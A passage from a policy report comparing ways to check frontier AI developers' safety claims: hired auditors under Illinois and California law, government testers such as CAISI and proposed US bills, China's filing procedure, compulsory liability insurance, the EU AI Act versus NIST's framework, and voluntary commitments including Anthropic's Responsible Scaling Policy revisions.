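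A conflict of interest can also arise when a developer's competitor invests in its auditor. Anthropic, for example, has a stake in Goodfire, which OpenAI named as one of its assessors. Article 31 expressly requires independence from a developer's competitors. The Illinois ban covers financial interests between the auditor and the company it audits, so it would not cover a competitor's investment in the auditor, though California's broader wording might. AEF-1 relies on disclosure for this kind of conflict too.

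The Illinois ban also refers to the auditing organisation, not its individual employees. A lead auditor who personally owned shares in the developer might therefore only have to disclose them. The act does not expressly stop a firm from designing a developer's internal controls and then auditing them, but it does require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may restrict this.

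California's legislators weakened AB 1405's rules on job changes between auditors and developers before passing it. According to CalMatters, an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets them apply for one within days. Legislators also narrowed the rule on auditors who come from the developer, so that it covers only those who had a material role in the work under audit. These changes leave more people available to do audits, but an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions.

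AB 1405 lets licensed accountants and accounting firms satisfy its independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates if they appear to break the law. This makes it easy for accounting firms to enter the market, though knowing how to audit a company's controls does not qualify someone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. AB 1405 requires the audit team as a whole to have the necessary expertise.

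Neither state prevents a developer from seeking out a sympathetic auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to make this harder, and call for work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body would set standards with government approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

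### Cost and the developer's choice

Audits cost money and take up engineers' time, and deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce some of the expense but not eliminate it. They worry that if only responsible developers pay for audits, they will be at a disadvantage, which is an argument for requiring audits of all the leading developers. The expense is easier to justify for large companies. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, even a $5 million audit would cost only 1 per cent of revenue. Illinois limits delays by auditing developers once a year instead of requiring an auditor's approval before each release.

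The Frontier Model Forum favours a more selective use of outside assessors. Its member companies typically have internal teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the safeguards against them. The forum says outsiders can help at both stages by confirming claims, supplementing the company's expertise and bringing independent methods. Skipping outside assessment for a minor update that adds little risk could save money. But if developers decide when an outside assessment is appropriate, they can skip it when it would embarrass them most.

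A company could also strengthen its internal review, as BSA, the software trade association, suggested in its comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This would be cheaper than an outside audit and keep sensitive information inside the company. A separate internal team might catch many honest mistakes, but its members would still work for the company whose product they were judging.

### Secrecy

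An auditor with access to model weights or details of safeguards could leak them, accidentally or deliberately. The audits that provide the most assurance require the deepest access, which increases this risk. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. They suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. In other cases, an AI system could summarise information for auditors without revealing all of it.

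These precautions can make an audit less informative. An auditor that cannot take away copies of test results will find it harder to recheck them later or defend its findings in a dispute. If the developer supplies the model that writes AI summaries, the auditor would have to trust a product of the company it is checking. Illinois at least requires the auditor to describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed, so readers of the report can judge how close the auditor came to the original evidence.

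### Too few auditors and too few standards

A legal duty to hire an auditor is of little use if nobody can do the work well. Auditors need to understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and few organisations have experts in all of these. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors. They also propose an accreditation programme with different certificates for different specialities, and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

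Illinois has given the audit market until 2028 to develop, and the requirement should attract auditors by guaranteeing them customers. But only companies with revenue above $500 million must buy these audits, so the market may stay small. A few auditors could then depend on a few clients, which would put their independence at risk.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature". According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber testified that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors and that a registry without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. The final law partly reflects this objection by requiring auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Customers can therefore learn from registration who an auditor is and what rules it must follow, but registration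 does not guarantee a good audit. The registry will also carry a notice that the state does not endorse the listed auditors.

SB 813 goes further by requiring the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Under an earlier, more ambitious plan, a new state commission would have published minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter standards for safety, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law gives the work to the existing agency and focuses on who qualifies as a verification organisation.

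### Fragmented rules

A developer operating across the US must deal with several state laws, which Levi and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork". They note that Illinois passed its act even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. Each additional audit regime could require a separate report on the same practices, with different criteria and deadlines.

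Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. This is largely true of safety frameworks, but only Illinois requires an audit, and the rules on auditor independence also differ. California's AB 1405 appears to cover audits of compliance with California law, so a firm that audits a Californian developer under Illinois law may not have to follow California's stricter rules on job changes and reviewing its own work.

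Both states have tried to limit duplication. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits and reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, if they meet its conditions. Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance instead of the state act. The federal rules would have to provide substantially equivalent protection, including independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting, so a federal law that only required developers to publish safety frameworks would not qualify.

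## The case for government testers and for insurers

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep the developer happy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to several laws and bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July 2026. The act would require the largest developers to retain licensed verification organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court.

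Some critics of these schemes would give the work to government testers instead, and others to insurers.

### What the UK and US institutes do

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers test leading models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and try to defeat the models' safeguards. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, so it began with no legal power to demand access to a model. It publishes research and some test results, but it does not certify models as safe, and developers decide whether to release them.

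The US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and also has no statute of its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute, and a bipartisan House proposal would write it into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

According to NIST's March 2026 briefing, CAISI measures general abilities such as software engineering and mathematics, looks for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and tests how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent. The centre also chairs a task force on national security risks whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. Government testers can therefore draw on secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that a private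 auditor would rarely have.

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through memoranda of understanding with leading developers. The memoranda also waive the companies' terms of service, so that testers can attack a model's safeguards without losing their accounts. In return, CAISI shares results confidentially to help developers improve their safeguards and to improve testing methods. Some results become public, such as the joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that the UK and US institutes published in late 2024. But CAISI can test a model whose weights anyone can download without the developer's cooperation, and it has published critical reports on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

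The public may therefore learn more from CAISI about foreign models than about American ones. CAISI's aims include spreading American AI at home and abroad, and the same briefing highlighted how much more vulnerable Chinese models were to hijacking. That finding may well be right, but a tester with a mission to promote one country's products also has a conflict of interest, even if no company pays it.

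### The Schatz–Warner bill

Since June 2026, the US has also had a voluntary framework for government review of leading models before release, under Executive Order 14409. On 29 September, President Trump and technology executives signed a joint commitment stating that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

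On the same day, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make government access compulsory. Warner and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had introduced it on 24 September, according to a press release from Schatz's office carried by Targeted News Service. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would create an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce. As Roll Call describes the bill, it has four main parts:

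- The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers.
- Developers of frontier models would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

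The 45 days come to about 32 working days, compared with the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most tests. The general deadline for reporting incidents, however, is twice as long as California's. A fixed waiting period would also reduce competitive pressure, because a company could no longer beat its rivals to market by cutting testing from six weeks to two.

Schatz based the case for the bill on conflicts of interest. He asked the Senate whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would regulate themselves when they could maximise their share price instead. He made the same point in an interview with Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, had written to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for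 binding government standards. The coalition, which included Consumer Reports, also wanted compulsory independent audits, so it saw a role for both public standards and private auditors.

Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz said that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He was working on a separate bill on catastrophic risk with senators from both parties. His objection has some force, since a board that writes the standards, tests the models and enforces the results has nobody to correct its mistakes. A right to appeal to a court would answer much of this objection while leaving the testing with the board.

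Other bills would give a government tester less power or put it in a different agency. Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in July, would have the NSA test models and offer guidance, but developers would decide what to do about any problems. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The bill covers models according to what they can do, including after modification, so a developer could not escape it by training a dangerous model with less compute, as it can under California's law. A board based at NIST would develop the tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, for compulsory testing by a federal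 body.

### China's filing procedure

China already requires companies to submit their assessments to the state before they offer many AI services to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most general chatbots. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to file.

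The developer assesses its own service or hires someone to do so. It then submits the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, along with material such as its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. Officials review the file and can test the model with their own questions. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the national regulator, which makes the final decision. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the procedure. A company that builds an app on a listed model generally goes through a simpler registration.

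A national standard on the security of generative AI, in force since November 2025, sets out what the developer has to test. It covers political content that the state prohibits, discrimination, commercial violations such as theft of trade secrets, and infringement of other people's rights. For services that need high reliability, such as medical advice, it also covers accuracy. The developer samples its training data and removes sources with too much unlawful or harmful material. It also builds a bank of test questions for the finished service and draws samples from it for three tests:

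| Test | What the developer measures | What the standard limits |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | The share of answers that are acceptable | The share must not be too low. |
| Questions the model should refuse | The share that it refuses | The share must not be too low. |
| Questions the model should answer | The share that it refuses | The share must not be too high. |

The third test stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question, which would get a perfect score on the second test. The standard sets the pass marks, so a developer cannot choose a lenient threshold for itself, as it can under Article 9 of the EU AI Act. The developer still writes many of the questions and could make them easy or train the model on them, but the officials' own questions are a check on this.

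Pass marks based on average failure rates suit failures that are common and individually minor. A developer can reasonably call it a low rate if its chatbot insults one user in a thousand, but the same rate is not reassuring when the failure is giving a user a working recipe for a nerve agent.

China's procedure shows that a state can review assessments before release without stopping companies from launching chatbots. It also shows that a government tester may serve the ruling party's interests as well as users'. The standard requires developers to protect users from discrimination and the party from criticism. American officials have a similar but milder political interest in models' answers. In its 2025 AI plan, the White House told them to check Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and CAISI has published on the subject.

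### Cooperation, politics and capacity

A government tester without a legal right of access has the same reason as a private evaluator to avoid offending developers. A law that guarantees access would remove most of this pressure, and the EU's AI Office already has legal power to evaluate general-purpose models itself. Even then, the tester needs the company's help to run an unfamiliar system properly. The developer might also retrain the model in the fourth week of a 45-day review, after the tester has spent three weeks on a version that nobody will use. The law would need to specify which changes restart the review period.

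Political influence is harder to remove. Lutnick's renaming of the US institute reflected the administration's move away from AI safety towards rapid growth, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). A later secretary could change the institute's priorities again without asking Congress. Government review can also be arbitrarily restrictive. In August 2026, Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained of the administration's "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and of opaque standards for judging whether a model threatened national security (Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). Their letter asked which agencies and officials evaluate risk, and on what legal authority they would restrict a model (Senator Schiff's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).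 The senators are the president's political opponents, but a developer would want answers to the same questions.

Supporters of public testing can reply that these are arguments for a statute. Congress could write the board's criteria into law, give its members fixed terms, require it to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. Politics could still influence the board, but a president would find it harder to change its conclusions than to rename an office.

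The board also might not know how to do its job yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on proposals for a federal framework, points out that these proposals depend on things that do not exist, including methods for measuring loss of control and a supply of certified assessors, and that would take several years to build. The main risk it identifies is that Congress could override state AI laws at once, leaving nothing in their place until the federal testers were ready. A public tester could start with the risks it can measure reasonably well, such as hacking, but its approval would then provide little information about the others.

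### Why an insurer might assess risk accurately

Liability insurance covers compensation that the policyholder legally owes to someone they have harmed. Many countries require drivers to have it. The Institute for Law & AI essay proposes requiring AI developers to buy it, instead of requiring certification by an auditor they hire. The developer would still pay the company assessing its risk, but that company would now be an insurer, which could lose its own money if it underestimated the risk.

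Suppose a developer wants one year of cover against a single accident that would cost $1 billion. If the chance of the accident is 1 per cent, the insurer will pay $10 million on average. It adds 20 per cent for costs and profit and charges $12 million. The table shows what happens if the insurer estimates the chance wrongly.

| Insurer's estimate | Premium | Result if the true chance is 1 per cent |
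|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | $2.4 million | The insurer loses $7.6 million a year on average, before its own costs. |
| 1 per cent | $12 million | The insurer has $2 million left on average for costs and profit. |
| 2 per cent | $24 million | A better-informed rival offers a lower price and takes the customer. |

An auditor can keep a client happy by accepting the developer's risk estimate of 0.2 per cent, but an insurer that accepts it can expect to lose money if the estimate is too low. The insurer therefore has good reason to pay for checks. It also has a reason not to exaggerate the risk, which a cautious regulator may lack.

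The premium also gives the developer a financial reason to add safeguards. If a new safeguard costs $3 million a year and halves the chance of an accident, the annual premium falls from $12 million to $6 million and the company saves $3 million a year overall. No official has to decide that the safeguard is necessary. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes this point about liability in general, arguing that it scales automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to companies, which are often best placed to make it.

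Compulsory insurance can make companies pay for risks that exceed their assets, which liability alone cannot do. A start-up with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than $50 million, whether it causes $100 million of harm or $1 billion, so it has little extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident. If it has to buy a $1 billion policy, it pays every year for a risk that it could otherwise leave to its victims.

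An insurer with several clients may also pay for safety work that none of them would fund alone. Another piece from the Institute for Law & AI explains this with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, which benefits a company that insures the whole street but not the owner of the house. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick and helped to spread fire prevention. In AI, a $10 million research project might reduce expected losses by $4 million at each of three developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all three would save $12 million.

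### What insurers cannot see or pay for

Philadelphia's fire insurers could inspect a wooden house and had seen many burn. AI insurers have few past losses to learn from, and a new model may fail in ways the old ones did not. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies lack of information as the most basic problem. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Insurers learned to price the risk but did little to reduce it, and CSIS finds that they never built the means to verify their customers' security.

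This is the strongest evidence against the proposal, because cyber insurers had the same financial reason to check that AI insurers would have. Checking is expensive, and an insurer can instead protect itself by raising all its prices, capping what it pays or excluding the risk from the policy. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* notes, citing the Financial Times, that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, explained that people see the technology as too much of a "black box".

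An insurer that cannot judge the model may judge the company instead. It might offer a famous developer with a polished safety framework a lower price than an unknown one, even if the unknown company's model is safer. The premium would then reflect the developer's self-assessment. Supporters can answer that insurers will eventually lose money on this mistake and learn from it. Insurers can learn this way from accidents that happen every year, but much less well from one that might happen once in fifty years.

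Catastrophes also exceed what insurers can pay. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But if the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected cost is $1 million a year, and it would charge about $1.2 million. That premium reflects only about a hundredth of the expected harm, so neither the insurer nor the developer has much financial reason to reduce the rest. Insurers also rely on their customers not having accidents at the same time, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and a single flaw could produce claims from all of them in one week.

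One reply is for developers to share the largest losses. US nuclear operators buy private insurance against accidents, and all of them contribute if one operator's accident costs more than that insurance covers. A similar pool would give leading AI developers a reason to watch each other. The government could also charge developers to cover losses above a limit, but then it would have to estimate the risk itself, so it would still need its own testers.

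Compulsory insurance would need other rules too. Developers would choose their insurers, and the cheapest might have so little capital that it would go bankrupt before paying a large claim. Such an insurer could be as lenient as any hired auditor, so regulators would have to check that it could pay. If no sound insurer would cover a model, the law would have to either keep that model off the market or waive the requirement for the models that insurers feared most.

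An insurer also cares only about harm for which someone can win compensation. It pays nothing, for example, for undetected bias in a hiring tool, or for an attack when a court cannot establish which company's model the attacker used.

Insurance might work better once someone else has produced reliable information about the models. A Fortune article (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that independent verification would let insurance markets emerge, and CSIS expects the market's other problems to become easier to fix once insurers have better information. An insurer could then require a government test or an audit before offering cover, and could choose the auditor itself, so the auditor would be working for a company that loses money if the report is too favourable.

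## What binding law adds to a voluntary framework: the EU AI Act and NIST compared

Auditors, government testers and insurers would each take some of the judgement away from the developer. This has not happened for most ordinary AI products, and the practical choice is whether developers assess themselves under voluntary guidance or binding law.

Suppose a US company builds a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs and ranks them for employers. It sells the tool in the United States, where it follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and in the European Union. It launches the tool in February 2028, two months after the AI Act's duties for hiring tools begin.

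### Scope, risks and the acceptable level

The company can use NIST's framework for one product and ignore it for the next, but compliance with the AI Act is mandatory. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows that it covers any developer that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and because ranking applicants involves profiling them, the company cannot exempt the tool. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, which gives the authorities someone in the EU to deal with.

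Both regimes then expect the company to work out what could go wrong. NIST counts harm to organisations, society and the environment as well as to individuals, so a company could rank a lawsuit against itself as its top risk. The EU's list of harms is shorter but compulsory. *Recital 65* in the Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, names health, safety and fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination.

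The company must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, according to the text of Article 9 reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. For a hiring tool, these might be school-leavers applying for apprenticeships, or people with a gap in their CV because of illness. A company using NIST's framework might consider these groups too, but could leave them out without breaking any rule.

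The EU AI Act and the NIST framework are most alike on acceptable risk, because under both the company sets the limit. Under the Act, the company must set it before testing, the limit must suit the tool's purpose, and an authority can later disagree with it. For example, the company could choose the same limit for both markets, allowing the shortlisting rates of men and women to differ by no more than 5 percentage points.

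### The bias test

The company runs the tool on 1,000 past applications, half from men and half from women. The tool shortlists 50 of the men (10 per cent) and 30 of the women (6 per cent). The difference is 4 percentage points, so the tool passes.

Another common measure gives the opposite result. Dividing 6 by 10 gives a ratio of 0.6, so a woman is 40 per cent less likely than a man to reach the shortlist. US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and the tool fails by that rule of thumb.

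The size of the test also matters. With 100 men and 100 women, the same rates would put 10 men and 6 women on the shortlist. Even if the tool treated both groups alike, a gap in rates at least that large would appear by chance roughly a third of the time. The company could therefore truthfully report finding no clear evidence of bias. With 500 people in each group, chance would produce such a gap in rates only about 2 per cent of the time.

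Neither the EU AI Act nor the NIST framework specifies which measure the company should use or how many applications it should test. A critic has stronger grounds to object under the EU rules, because a 5-point limit hardly suits the purpose of a tool that shortlists fewer than one applicant in ten. The tool could shortlist 10 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women and stay within that limit.

NIST's guidance goes further than the Act on one point. The Playbook advises developers to record the metrics they rejected, so a developer following it would document the ratio if anyone had considered it. The Act apparently does not require developers to list measures they never calculated.

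Binding law can also permit things that guidance cannot. The company needs to know applicants' ethnic origin to test for ethnic bias, but EU data-protection law normally forbids companies to process such data. The AI Act makes an exception, which the EU widened in its 2026 amendments. The developer of a high-risk system may use sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Developers can already rely on the exception to prepare for the high-risk duties.

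To protect applicants' privacy, the exception bars the developer from giving other parties access to the data. An outside auditor would therefore find it hard to repeat the test, which leaves the developer in control of one of the most important checks for discrimination.

### The file and the release

If the company has followed NIST's framework thoroughly, it already has much of the material for the EU's technical file. It can reuse its description of the tool's purpose, list of affected groups, reasons for choosing a metric, test results and plan for monitoring the tool in use. NIST's Govern function also calls for "accountability structures" that make particular teams responsible for risk (NIST), and the company can carry these over into the quality management system the Act requires.

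NIST's official mapping, the *Crosswalk*, is of limited help with this work. It is a draft that compares the framework with the AI Act as the Commission first proposed it, and with three other documents. It matches qualities that a trustworthy system should have, such as NIST's "valid and reliable" with the proposed Act's robustness and accuracy. The company can see that both cover accuracy, but not whether a particular test report would satisfy the final Act.

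A separate, more detailed mapping covers ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for managing AI. It pairs NIST's advice to keep an inventory of AI systems with the standard's controls for documenting data, tools, computing resources and staff (NIST). The mapping would help a company seeking ISO certification, but certification does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

The NIST file would not meet all of the EU's requirements. The company may have skipped some subcategories, whereas the EU file has to cover every requirement for high-risk systems, including human oversight and cybersecurity. The company's test reports may lack the dates and signatures that the EU requires. The company also has to write instructions for employers, which a file meant for internal use might not contain.

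The quality management system may take the most work, because it covers the whole organisation, but the company will at least have a harmonised standard to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that this standard, the first for the Act, appeared that month. The others were still in preparation, so developers had no harmonised standard for measuring bias.

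In the US, the company's managers look at the 4-point gap and decide whether to launch. If the tool had failed, they could have relaxed the limit and launched anyway under NIST's framework, but not under the EU rules.

Because the tool passed, the company completes the EU's internal control procedure and the formalities that follow. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, explains in a guide for developers that a company remains responsible for the assessment even if it outsourced the design. It also describes the CE mark as an indicator of compliance, not a test of it. No outsider has examined the tool in either market.

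### A complaint a year later

The tool ranked two women low, one in Atlanta and one in Lyon, and in February 2029 both complain. NIST's framework recommends giving people a way to report problems and contest results, so the company may have a form for the woman in Atlanta to fill in, but the framework does not oblige it to answer her. She can bring a discrimination claim under US law, most likely against the employer, and a court could then order the company to produce any records it kept.

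The woman in Lyon can also use discrimination law. The AI Act further allows her to ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, and to complain to the national authority that supervises the market, which can demand the technical file. A public body that enforces equality law can also request documents from that authority, which should respond without undue delay under the 2026 amendments.

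The authority has an easy case if the company has no file. A complete file will show that the tool shortlisted 50 men and 30 women, and that the company set a limit of 5 points before the test. To act against the company for discrimination in the tool's results, the authority would probably have to show that this limit was inappropriate. The company would reply that it followed its own procedure and that no official standard set a different limit. The Act gives the authority the evidence it needs to start this argument, but it has no rule for deciding whether the limit was appropriate.

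| | NIST's framework | EU AI Act, for this tool |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, unless a contract or another law refers to it | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Who sets acceptable risk | The company | The company, before testing; an authority can challenge it |
| Required documents | None | Technical file, quality management system, instructions, monitoring plan and declaration |
| Outside check | Optional | None before sale; authorities can inspect afterwards |
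| Disclosure | None required | Public database entry; full file to authorities on request |
| Penalty | None | Fines, or removal from the market |

### A chemical industry code without sanctions

The last row of the table matters only if companies behave differently when someone can punish them. Evidence on this comes from a chemical industry scheme that resembled NIST's framework in several ways.

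In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole industry, and in October 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing pollution, but each firm set its own targets and sent in a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when researchers examined the programme.

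King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the reports that US plants must make to the Environmental Protection Agency about their releases of toxic chemicals. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including several years before the programme began. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

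Firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster, and in some of their models members improved more slowly than other firms. After 1990, the rest of the industry began improving faster, while members continued at about the same rate as before.

King and Lenox suggest that a code without sanctions can act as a "smoke screen". A careless firm that joins looks like a careful one, and after an accident it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A developer that advertises its use of NIST's framework could benefit in the same way, and in Texas using the framework can even give it a legal defence.

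The negative effect disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude that the programme did not help than that it did harm. Their models explained only a small part of the variation in emissions. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study measured only toxic emissions, not workplace accidents or care in transporting chemicals. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so firms were responding to some kind of pressure even if Responsible Care was not the source.

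King and Lenox contrast the programme with a US nuclear industry programme that other researchers had judged highly successful. A government regulator backed the nuclear programme and could inspect plants and shut them down. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs sanctions from outsiders who are well informed about each firm.

The chemical industry later moved some way in this direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), defenders of the industry's programme replied that it had replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King has since argued in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful schemes often use outside checks and draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. If so, a voluntary framework may work better when companies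 expect that ignoring it will lead to a law.

### Promises about AI

AI companies have also made voluntary promises, and outsiders have tried to check them. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having their models tested for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on safety.

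Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company, two of the researchers independently looked for public evidence from the company itself that it had met each indicator by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

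The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only Google and Inflection supplied enough evidence that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

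A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence, so these scores do not show that companies broke half their promises. For most of the commitments, the companies had never agreed to publish any evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some high scores are equally hard to interpret. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such products passed automatically.

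The study does establish that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, the public could not tell whether they had kept their word. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the commitments, which were vague and included no monitoring procedure. The EU's technical file would fix much of this for the authorities, because a developer must hold evidence for each requirement. It would help the public less, because the public cannot see the file.

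A company can also change a voluntary promise once it becomes difficult to keep. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the framework as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set it recommended for the whole industry. It also introduced a roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as public targets "rather than being hard commitments".

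Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and become more concerned with competitiveness, so the joint action that the policy had counted on did not happen.
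- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguard levels so that it could easily meet them, but argued that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. The new version also added duties, including a risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, a review by outside experts.

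These reasons are all plausible, but they also suit a company that wants to keep releasing models, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much the commercial motive mattered. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice. But it expresses concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

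*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who helped design the original policy, argues that people should judge each revision on its merits rather than treat every one as a betrayal. The author would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if revisions were going to be so hard to make. This is a drawback of holding companies to voluntary promises, since those that promise little have nothing to retract. A legal minimum would reduce the problem because it would apply however little a company promised.

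Legislators can also loosen their rules. Five months after Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the EU's amendments to the AI Act postponed the duties for hiring tools. Changing the law requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, but Anthropic could revise its policy on its own. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

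### An untested law

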